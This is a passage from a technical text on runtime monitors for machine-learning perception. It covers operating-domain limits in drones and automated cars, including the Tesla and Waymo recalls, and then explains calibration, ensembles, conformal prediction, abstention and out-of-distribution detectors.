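The taped lens did not violate the limits on altitude, speed or angle, so those checks could not detect it. A separate image check could detect it by measuring the share of pixels that lie on an edge, which was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the others. Brightness, saturation and contrast hardly differed between the two sets.

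The monitor annotated the video for an operator on the ground and was not connected to the autopilot. The researchers made the comparison above afterwards, by dropping the images that broke a limit. The tests therefore don't show whether the monitor would stop an aircraft from landing on someone. The ODD also ends 20 m above the ground, so an air taxi using this detector would have to determine whether the pad was clear before descending below that height. It would need some other safeguard in case a person walked onto the pad later.

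### When the driver is the monitor

Road vehicles have had automated systems with written limits for years, but manufacturers have disagreed about whether the car should enforce them. The dispute began with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed. It is Level 2 automation in SAE's scheme, which means the driver must supervise the car at all times.

In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had designed the steering function for roads without crossing traffic, but the car let drivers switch it on elsewhere. After investigating, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued recommendation H-17-41 in 2017, asking Tesla and five other manufacturers to build in safeguards that limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The NTSB can't enforce its recommendations. The other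 five manufacturers replied, but Tesla had not formally responded by October 2021, when the NTSB's chair wrote to Tesla's chief executive about the recommendation.

Tesla argued to NTSB investigators that ODD limits don't apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. This makes the driver the ODD monitor, which has some logic, since the driver is supposed to be watching and can notice many things that no sensor measures. But a driver who has used the system on the wrong kind of road many times without trouble has little reason to stop. In March 2019, another Tesla driver died in a very similar crash at Delray Beach, Florida, again with Autopilot on and a lorry crossing the car's path.

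The road type is also one of the easiest conditions to check, because a satellite position and a map are enough. General Motors' Super Cruise, launched in 2017, worked only on divided highways in its map. Relying on the driver to check the road type would be much harder to justify than relying on them to judge a condition such as glare.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in the United States after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The software update added alerts and further checks on the driver, including when the steering function was used outside controlled-access highways, but it did not block use there. In April 2024, after crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate.

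UN Regulation 157 sets much firmer limits for Level 3 systems, in which the driver may stop watching the road but must take over on request. Because the driver may not be watching, the vehicle has to monitor the operating conditions itself. The original regulation allowed the system to run only at up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. The manufacturer must declare any further conditions, and the vehicle must detect when they no longer hold and ask the driver to take over.

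Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under this regulation in December 2021, for use on motorways at up to 60 km/h. To check the written condition about wet roads, the car has a dedicated sensor in a wheel arch, separate from its cameras. These limits mean the owner can use the system only on a small part of most journeys. A driverless taxi company can't accept limits that narrow, and its cars have no driver to take over.

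### Limits before a trip and during it

Before a trip, a driverless taxi company can apply a limit by removing a road from the map, keeping routes inside a geofence, or holding all its cars back because of the weather. During the trip, the car has to detect that a condition has changed and respond.

A limit set in advance doesn't depend on the car recognising anything, and it leaves plenty of time to act. But it is crude, because a weather hold may suspend service across a whole city when only a few streets could flood. It also fails if the water arrives before the warning. A limit applied during the trip can be as narrow as one flooded lane, but it depends on the car's sensors and on the car having somewhere safe to go. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, needed both kinds of limit in 2026 and had trouble with each.

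### Waymo and standing water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. The flood swept the car into a creek. Waymo gave this date in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), but FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* gives 21 April.

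The recall covered all 3,791 driverless-capable cars running the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's software. Waymo described the defect as a failure to stop on higher-speed roads after detecting a flooded lane that the car may be unable to cross. The detection therefore worked, at least in San Antonio, but the link between detecting the condition and acting on it failed. The DLR researchers had not yet built such a link.

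Waymo responded the same day with limits that apply before a trip. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude additional conditions in which a car was likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Because Waymo owns all the cars, it could apply these limits to the whole fleet at once. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. In its 6 May recall filing, Waymo called the restrictions an interim remedy and said it was still developing the final one.

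The restrictions soon failed to keep an empty car off a flooded road in Atlanta, where it stood for about an hour. More than two inches of rain fell on the city during the afternoon rush hour on 20 May. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that roads had flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. The company uses those alerts as one input among several, but its other internal triggers hadn't taken effect either, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. Waymo said that this was the only vehicle in the city that needed recovery and that the storm had held up "a handful" of others. One passenger told the newspaper that her taxi first got stuck at a flooded church while trying to pull over for safety.

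Atlanta showed that a weather alert is an unreliable sign of water on the road, because the alert can be late and some floods aren't caused by weather. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how a car would respond to water from a burst main, and Waymo did not answer. Only a check during the trip could detect that water, and Waymo was still working on the software for it.

Such a check can also be too cautious. In early May, a Waymo car in Austin stopped and blocked traffic, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that human drivers in the next lane drove through without difficulty. Water depth is hard to judge from the surface, and Waymo, which had just lost a car to a creek, probably prefers unnecessary stops to driving into deep water.

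Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Austin, Dallas and Houston in May as a stopgap for bad weather. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, said in Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* that a pause was right in the short term, but that a taxi service can't work in the long term if it can't run in bad weather, because people still need to travel.

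The problem returned on 18 November, when heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported that one Waymo car blocked a flooded intersection and another was disabled on a flooded boulevard. Waymo suspended service at about 11 a.m. The recall concerned higher-speed roads, so its restrictions may not have applied to these streets.

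When forecasters predicted more storms the following week, Waymo acted earlier this time, stopping its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, before the expected flooding. It did so after several days of discussion with the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The newspaper's account of the flood recall still mentioned only the tighter weather limits and the further software Waymo had said it was working on, and there was no public sign of a final remedy seven months after San Antonio.

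These events are few compared with the amount of driving. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it provided more than half a million trips a week. But floods affect many cars at once, so an average over all trips is a poor guide to how the cars behave on a day of heavy rain.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's second recall of 2026 over operating limits involved freeway construction zones and covered 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation software. Waymo described thirteen events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six of them, in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, cars drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about and responded to closures.

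Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered active construction lanes. Waymo gave two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The distinction matters for the design of a monitor because better recognition would fix only the first cause. In the second case, the car may detect that the lane is closed and enter it anyway, much as the car in San Antonio had detected the water.

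Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May. On 16 June it began installing updated software that addressed both causes and made the car slow down when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also took measures outside the car, including getting better information about planned closures and giving remote staff more scope to help a car that had entered a closure. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the fleet four days later. Public freeway rides then returned, starting in Phoenix.

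Despite the remedy, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car-news site AutoSpies' summary of a later filing, reports eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo said none caused a collision or an injury.

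California could respond because the ODD is also a legal limit there. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve the conditions in which Waymo offers driverless service. It approved an expanded ODD on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets too.

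Banning the cars from freeways is the crudest solution, since a car that never enters a freeway doesn't have to recognise a closed lane on one. For planned closures, a narrower restriction could in principle work, because an operator that receives the schedule in time can take a single ramp off the map for the night. A crew closing a lane after a crash gives no such notice, nor does a police officer slowing traffic, so the car has to rely on its own perception or on a report from another vehicle.

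On 19 November, Waymo filed a further recall for closed freeway lanes, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo is still developing the remedy, and the DMV will lift its ban only after the company demonstrates that its corrections work. A separate recall filed the same day covered a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car stopped at the officer's signal, but when other traffic briefly hid the officer, it moved off and hit another vehicle. The software apparently treated losing sight of the officer as the end of the instruction. A monitor makes the same mistake when it accepts an output because its sensor has stopped reporting. Waymo had finished updating its cars for the intersection fault on 6 November.

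## Confidence scores and refusing to answer

A monitor that checks altitude or road type can't detect wrong answers while the system is inside its operational design domain (ODD). The DLR drone's detector missed about one person in eight even within its ODD. The model's own confidence score may help catch such errors, because it is available for every input with almost no extra computation. But the score is useful only if it falls when the model is likely to be wrong, including when conditions have changed.

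### From raw scores to probabilities

A classifier's last layer gives each category a raw score, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K of K categories into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose a camera system for detecting other air traffic classifies objects as helicopters, aeroplanes or background, and its logits for one object are 5, 2 and 1 respectively. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum gives 93.6% for a helicopter, 4.7% for an aeroplane and 1.7% for background.

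Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −5, −8 and −9 also give 93.6% for a helicopter. Low logits may mean that no category fits the object well, but softmax discards that information. Energy scores, covered in the next section, keep it. An unusual input can also raise the softmax score. The last layer multiplies the features it receives by fixed weights, so doubling the features about doubles the logits. Logits of 10, 4 and 2 give 99.7% for a helicopter, even if the model never saw features that large in training.

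Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained models to read handwritten digits and then gave them images of letters from a different dataset. Most of the methods they tested gave confident answers, although no digit could be right.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among many answers given with 70% confidence, about 70% should be right. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the flight-software company Daedalean, warns that softmax outputs look like probabilities but need not be calibrated. It notes that researchers found neural networks well calibrated in 2005 but badly calibrated in 2017, after models had grown and training methods had changed.

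The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An engineer sorts test predictions into bins by confidence and compares the mean confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. Here are 100 invented predictions:

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
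| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

ECE is the average gap, weighted by the share of predictions in each bin: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.09. This model is overconfident in every bin.

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still produce confidence scores that are not useful to a monitor. If 90% of the scans at a clinic are healthy, a model that answers "healthy, 90%" every time has an ECE of zero but does not show which patients are ill. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, especially when the test set is small.

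### Temperature scaling

Developers can correct confidence after training with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the logits 5, 2 and 1 become 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in the label "helicopter" falls from 93.6% to 73.6%. A temperature below 1 raises confidence.

Developers choose T using labelled examples kept out of training. They pick the value that minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. This penalises confident mistakes heavily. The penalty is about 0.7 when the correct answer gets 50% and 4.6 when it gets 1%.

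Temperature scaling leaves the highest logit the highest, so the model's answers don't change. With only two categories, the order of inputs from most to least confident doesn't change either, so a monitor that rejects the least confident tenth would reject the same inputs as before. Temperature scaling helps an engineer who wants a threshold of 95% to correspond to a 95% chance of being right, but it adds little to the monitor's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

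### Calibration after a shift

The temperature T is a single number chosen using familiar data. If fog makes the model wrong more often without lowering its confidence to match, the same T applies to the foggy images and can't correct the overconfidence.

Ovadia and colleagues measured this with 80 distortions of ordinary photographs: 16 types, such as blur, each at five strengths. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, temperature scaling cut the median ECE across the distortions from 0.127 to 0.049, but in a quarter of the cases the ECE was still 0.180 or more. They also randomly replaced some input values in data about clicks on online advertisements, and there temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

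Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that newer image classifiers, unlike older ones, tend to be underconfident on familiar data. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of one of them, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016 on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs. Distortion lowers accuracy faster than confidence, so it partly cancelled the uncorrected models' underconfidence, and their calibration improved as the images got worse. Temperature scaling removed the underconfidence that would have offset this effect, and it increased the ECE of another model, EVA, by 0.034 at the strongest distortion.

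In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite pictures with simulated cloud. They trained only a final layer for the task and left each model's main network unchanged. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear pictures to 34% at the middle of five cloud levels. For the models pretrained on satellite or aerial images, average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.034 on clear pictures to 0.400 at that cloud level. With temperature scaling fitted on 400 clear pictures, their average ECE at the same cloud level was still 0.403.

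Choosing the model that was best calibrated on clear pictures did not help either, because the models' order on clear pictures was almost unrelated to their order on cloudy ones. The rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, which represents many possible functions instead of one, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled the error on clear pictures, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

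Simulated cloud is a harsh test, and real changes may be milder. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts. Four of the tasks were medical, including mammograms from different scanners and tissue slides prepared with different stains. The team found that adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data, about one for every ten familiar images, was an easy way to improve a single model's calibration after a shift. This worked even for medical images, which look nothing like the textures, but it often made calibration worse on familiar data, much as the Gaussian process did.

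A developer therefore has to decide which conditions matter most and measure calibration in each. For a car, that means separate labelled test sets for rain, dusk and any other condition in the ODD that affects the images. A single ECE over all of them could be low even when the calibration error in the rarest condition is large.

### Noisy data and missing data

A model can be uncertain because the input does not contain enough information. Cima and colleagues show a 12-megapixel image in which a helicopter occupies a single pixel. More training images would not reveal what that pixel is. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty can also come from disagreement about the right answer. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) represents the correct label as the distribution of human annotators' answers. If six out of ten readers call a scan abnormal, 60% is a better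 target for the model than 100%.

A model can also be uncertain because its training data included too few similar cases. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it. A model's prediction for a large, sharp picture of an unusual aircraft might have a lot of epistemic uncertainty but little aleatoric uncertainty.

The difference affects what a system should do next. If the helicopter is too small to identify, waiting a few seconds may help, because it will look larger as it gets closer. Waiting won't help much if the aircraft type was missing from the training data. A single softmax output does not distinguish between these cases, and as the digit experiment showed, it may not reflect the second kind of uncertainty at all.

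### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting values. The system runs all of them and averages their probabilities. Where training data were plentiful, the networks should make similar predictions. Elsewhere the data constrain their predictions less, so disagreement can indicate a lack of data.

Suppose five networks each give a blurred object a 50% chance of being a helicopter and a 50% chance of being an aeroplane. For a second object, two networks give a helicopter 95%, two give it 5% and one gives it 50%. The average is 50% both times, but only the second object has caused disagreement. The following formula measures it:

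disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. It gives 0 for the blurred object and about 0.57 for the other one.

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Ordinary dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at run time. The system processes the same input several times, with different units off each time, and averages the results.

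Both methods multiply the amount of computation. Ovadia and colleagues give these costs for k networks or k passes, and the table adds the ECE that a quarter of their distorted image sets equalled or exceeded:

| Method | Computation per input | Storage | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 0.288 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | about 1 | 1 | 0.180 | 0.129 |
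| Monte Carlo dropout | k | 1 | 0.174 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | k | k | 0.110 | 0.053 |

The ensembles had ten networks and the dropout models made 128 passes, but five networks or five passes gave most of the benefit. Even five can be too many for a vehicle. A camera that takes 20 pictures a second leaves 50 milliseconds to process each one. A network that needs 20 milliseconds would take 100 to run five times in a row, so the car would need more hardware to run them in parallel. Applying dropout only before the last layer takes much less computation, but in these experiments it produced lower uncertainty estimates for unfamiliar inputs than full dropout.

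Cima and colleagues suggest treating successive video frames as repeated measurements, which requires no extra networks. This can show that an answer is unstable, but a network that misidentifies an object the same way in every frame will look certain.

An ensemble's members can make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data, and how much they have in common seems to matter. Roschewitz and colleagues combined three separately trained models and found better calibration than for single models, both on familiar data and after real shifts. Calibrating each model before averaging worked best after a shift. Lehmann and colleagues' ensembles had five final layers on top of one unchanged network. For one satellite model, Prithvi, this cut the ECE by 0.026 at the middle cloud level but raised it by 0.027 under full cloud. If the shared network turns a cloudy picture into misleading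 features, all five final layers receive them, which may explain the weaker result.

### Accepting only the confident answers

Selective prediction lets a system refuse to answer. The system accepts the model's answer when confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person or a fallback. The share of cases it accepts is called its coverage. A higher threshold lowers coverage and should lower the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

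In an invented example, a model gives ten answers. Seven are right, with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74 and 0.58, and three are wrong, with confidences of 0.91, 0.66 and 0.52.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 4 | 1 | 40% | 25% |
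| 0.92 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 makes this system worse by both measures. The higher threshold rejects three correct answers, which lowers coverage, but still accepts the mistake scored 0.91, so the error rate among accepted answers rises. Confident mistakes like this one limit any threshold, because a threshold high enough to reject them also rejects every correct answer with a lower score.

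Confident errors can be common when inputs are unfamiliar. Ovadia and colleagues trained models to recognise ten classes of bacteria from genetic sequences, then tested them with sequences from 60 other classes mixed in. Even with the best method, more than 35% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Lehmann and colleagues also tested refusal on their satellite pictures. Rejecting the least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy on clear pictures, but the benefit fell towards zero as the cloud thickened. Low accuracy under thick cloud partly explains this. At the thickest cloud level only 15% of answers were right, so even if every rejected answer had been wrong, accuracy would have risen only to about 17% (0.15/0.90).

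Their second measure is more informative because it uses the whole risk-coverage curve. It is the area under the curve minus the area for a perfect ranking, in which every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. This excess rose from 0.038 on clear pictures to 0.187 at the middle cloud level. Confidence had become much worse at ranking the answers, so a different threshold would not have solved the problem. The researchers suggest looking for signs of shift in the network's internal values instead, an approach the next section covers.

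### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers, or a single number with a range. The developer chooses how often the sets may omit the correct answer, and the method calculates how large they must be. The method works with an existing model and needs only extra labelled cases for calibration.

First, the developer defines a nonconformity score, which is high when an answer fits the model's output poorly. For a classifier, it can be 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the answer. The developer then computes the score of the correct answer in each calibration case and sorts the scores.

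With 999 calibration cases and a permitted error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. To see why, imagine adding the score of one new case to the list. If the new case is just like the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. It therefore has a 950 in 1,000 chance of being in one of the first 950 places. Ignoring ties, that happens exactly when it is no higher than the 950th smallest calibration score. For n cases and an error rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

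k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

At run time, the system returns the set of categories whose scores are at or below the threshold. If the threshold, the 950th score, is 0.85, the set contains every category with a probability of at least 0.15. With probabilities of 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%, the system returns "helicopter or aeroplane". The system could act when the set contains one category and refuse when the set contains more.

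The set is guaranteed to include the correct answer with a probability of at least 95%. This holds even for a poor model, though its sets will be larger. But the guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. Cases drawn at random from one population satisfy this. If the developer calibrates on images from a few airports and an aircraft then approaches a new one, the new images may be systematically harder, and their scores may be more likely to fall in the last 50 places. The same can happen in fog. A later section covers methods that use this weakness to test for drift.

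The 95% is also an average over all cases. Suppose a hospital's scanner produces 90% of its images in a standard mode and 10% in a rarely used one. If the sets omit the correct diagnosis for 3% of the standard images and 23% of the others, the overall error rate is still 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%. The hospital can calculate a separate threshold for each mode. At a 5% error rate, each group needs at least 19 labelled cases, because with fewer the formula gives a position past the end of the list. Reliable estimates need many more, and someone must first identify the groups.

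When a system refuses some cases, its error rate on the rest can also exceed the guaranteed rate, because the guarantee covers all the sets together. Suppose the system answers only when a set has one category, which happens in 600 of 1,000 cases, and the correct answer is missing from 50 of the 1,000 sets (5%). If all 50 are among those 600, 8.3% of the system's answers are wrong.

### A conformal runway detector

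*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the boxes a detector draws around runways. A landing system would crop the image to the box and then look for the runway's corners, so a box that cuts off a corner can lead to a wrong estimate of the aircraft's position.

They used LARD, the runway dataset described earlier, and two versions of YOLO, a widely used detector. On the standard measure, which requires only sufficient overlap between the predicted and true boxes, the detectors scored 96.9% and 98.1%. When the researchers also required the predicted box to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to 0.8% and 1.3%, because a box can overlap the runway almost perfectly and still cut a few pixels off one side.

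The nonconformity score measures how far the true box extends beyond the predicted one, separately for each side. The researchers allowed a total error rate of 30% and divided it equally among the four sides. If each side fails at most 7.5% of the time, the chance that at least one fails can't exceed 30%. They then moved each side of the predicted box outwards by its threshold, either by a fixed number of pixels or in proportion to the size of the box.

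The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, against a target of 70%. Each side moved by 7 to 12 pixels on average, depending on the version. Coverage was slightly above the target because the calculation allows for each side failing separately, while one bad box can fail on several sides at once. Scores on the stricter measure rose from about 1% to between 53% and 57%.

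The experiment shows that a small, calculated margin can fix a defect that the usual score does not reveal. But a 30% error rate is far too high for landing an aircraft, and lowering it would require larger boxes, which make the corners harder to locate precisely. The coverage figure also counts only runways for which the detector produced a matching box, so it leaves out runways the detector missed. Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on calibration data that match the conditions of use.

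*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes another way to reject bad runway estimates. Its network locates several points on the runway and gives an uncertainty for each, which the paper reports is well calibrated on its runway images. The system then applies an integrity check adapted from satellite navigation, where a receiver compares more signals than it needs and looks for disagreement. Because the check uses the runway's geometry as well as the network's confidence, it may catch a confident error in one point, as long as the other points are right.

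### Refusal by language models

A language model also uses softmax, but to assign probabilities to possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. The same clinical answer can be worded in many ways, and the model divides its probability among them. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" might get 45% each, although together they give the diagnosis 90%. The probability of a particular wording is therefore a poor measure of confidence in the facts.

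A hospital could instead ask the model to state its confidence. The reply is more generated text, so the hospital would have to check its calibration on labelled cases, as with any other score. The hospital could also have the model generate several answers and count how many agree in meaning. Like Monte Carlo dropout, this takes more computation, about five times as much for five answers, and can miss a mistake that the model repeats.

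Longer documents need a confidence threshold for each statement. If a discharge letter contains 20 statements and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the whole letter has only a 67% chance of being right. If one dose is doubtful, the system can flag it for the doctor to check instead of refusing to write the letter and losing the other 19 statements.

A model may also refuse because the record doesn't contain the answer. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) separates this problem from covariate shift. When part of the evidence is missing, the input may no longer determine the answer. The paper studies questions about videos, but the distinction also applies to a patient's file with a missing medication page. A model could fill the gap with the usual dose for the condition and be right often enough to look well calibrated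 on average. A hospital can test for this by removing the relevant page from some of its test records and counting how often the model still gives a dose.

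## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A confidence score comes from the end of a network, so it can't reflect information that earlier layers have discarded. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input detector can use data from earlier stages, including the raw input.

Developers usually choose what share of familiar inputs a detector may reject, say 5%, and set its threshold to match using familiar inputs kept out of training, much as in conformal prediction. This requires no OOD examples, which helps because nobody can collect a representative sample of all unfamiliar inputs. But it doesn't show what share of OOD inputs the detector will miss.

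### Brightness, saturation, entropy and edges

The simplest detectors measure general properties of an image and ignore what it shows. For the DLR drone, Torens and colleagues interviewed experts on machine perception and chose four properties, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

| Property | Computation | What an extreme value may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Mean grey value, divided by 255 | Under- or overexposure |
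| Saturation | Mean colour saturation, divided by 255 | Haze |
| Entropy | Spread of the grey values, divided by 8 | Low contrast |
| Edge amount | Share of pixels that differ strongly from their neighbours | Blur |

The monitor calculates entropy with the formula used for ensembles in the previous section, applied to the share of pixels with each grey value. With 256 possible values, entropy can't exceed 8 bits. An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.125 after dividing by 8. To find edges, the monitor applies a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with those around it, and counts the pixels where the result is at least 25.

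Brightness, saturation and entropy don't depend on where the pixels are, so shuffling an image's pixels would leave all three unchanged. This helps explain why only the edge amount revealed the tape over the drone's lens, because blur mainly mixes neighbouring pixels.

A threshold also applies only to the exact definition of the property it was set for. Cima and colleagues compute brightness from the highest colour channel value at each pixel instead of the grey value, so a pure blue image has a brightness of 1, whereas the usual conversion to grey gives about 0.11.

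For each property, the DLR monitor fits a beta distribution to the values in the training images. The density of a beta distribution is proportional to

xᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹,

where a and b determine its shape. The developer then cuts off the tails. With a = b = 2 and a cut of 1% at each end, the monitor accepts values between 0.059 and 0.941. A curve like this has a single hump. If the training images come from midday and dusk, with nothing in between, the fitted curve covers the gap, and the monitor accepts a brightness that the model has never seen.

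Dario and colleagues built a similar monitor for their runway detector and rejected an image if any of the four values was outside its limits. Separate limits ignore unusual combinations, as they did for operating conditions. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlation:

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here x holds the image's properties, μ their means in the training data, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each property varies and how the properties vary together. Suppose brightness and saturation have a correlation of 0.9. An image one standard deviation above the mean in both has a distance of about 1.0. An image one standard deviation above the mean in brightness and one below in saturation has a distance of about 4.5. Both images would probably fall within separate limits on brightness and saturation, but a cutoff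 of 3 on the distance rejects the second.

These checks take only a few passes over the pixels and can run before the model does. Their weakness is that they discard most of the information in an image, reducing the 786,432 numbers in a 512 by 512 pixel colour image to four. Cima and colleagues point out that if these four properties have a different distribution from the training data, so do the images, but images can differ greatly from the training data and still have ordinary properties. For example, a sharp, well-lit picture of a Chinese traffic sign would pass the checks.

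The monitor also doesn't measure which inputs the model can tolerate. When Dario and colleagues added the weakest of three levels of random noise to their test images, the monitor rejected over 99% of the noisy images, although the runway detector was still correct on about 68% of them.

It is safer to measure brightness before correcting the image, because software can brighten a dark picture until it passes the brightness check but can't restore details that the camera never recorded. Cima and colleagues warn that correction only moves the change to another property, which perhaps nobody is tracking.

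### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input to a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Developers train it on familiar data only, expecting it to rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly. The score for an input x with n values and a reconstruction x̂ is the mean squared error:

error = (1/n) × Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)².

Autoencoders often rebuild unfamiliar inputs poorly, but Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that this can fail completely as a way to detect them. In their simplest case, the training points all lie on a diagonal line, for example at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The autoencoder can store each point as one number, its position along the line. It rebuilds a new point at (1, 3), which is off the line, as (2, 2), so each coordinate is off by 1. But it rebuilds (1000, 1000) perfectly,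 although that point is far from the training data, because it has learned the line but not the range of the training points along it.

The proof covers linear autoencoders, and most practical ones aren't linear. But many use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, these units may stop switching on or off, which makes the network behave like a linear one there. Bouman and Heskes found such regions of low error in small artificial datasets. Networks with smoother units extrapolated less but could still rebuild points in the gap between two groups of training data.

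They also trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, compressing each image to two numbers. When they decoded a pair of numbers away from those of the training digits, the resulting image shared some features with the digits but didn't resemble any of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47, so any threshold that accepted even one training digit would also have accepted this image.

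Bouman and Heskes searched for these failures deliberately, so their experiment doesn't show how often a camera would produce such an image. The failures appeared only for some choices of digits and some random starts, and some regions of low error vanished after one round of training and came back after the next. Ordinary tests therefore can't easily rule them out. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching a trained autoencoder for such inputs before relying on it.

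Reconstruction requires running a second network on every input. It can also be used on data other than images. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, applies it to a machine's state or to a short stretch of its movement. It warns against treating the reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that something is abnormal.

Cima and colleagues describe an automatic taxiing system for aircraft that included an autoencoder alongside checks on position and a conventional image-processing algorithm. Its developers called the autoencoder "not a trusted component" and did not use it to enforce safety.

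### Likelihood under a generative model

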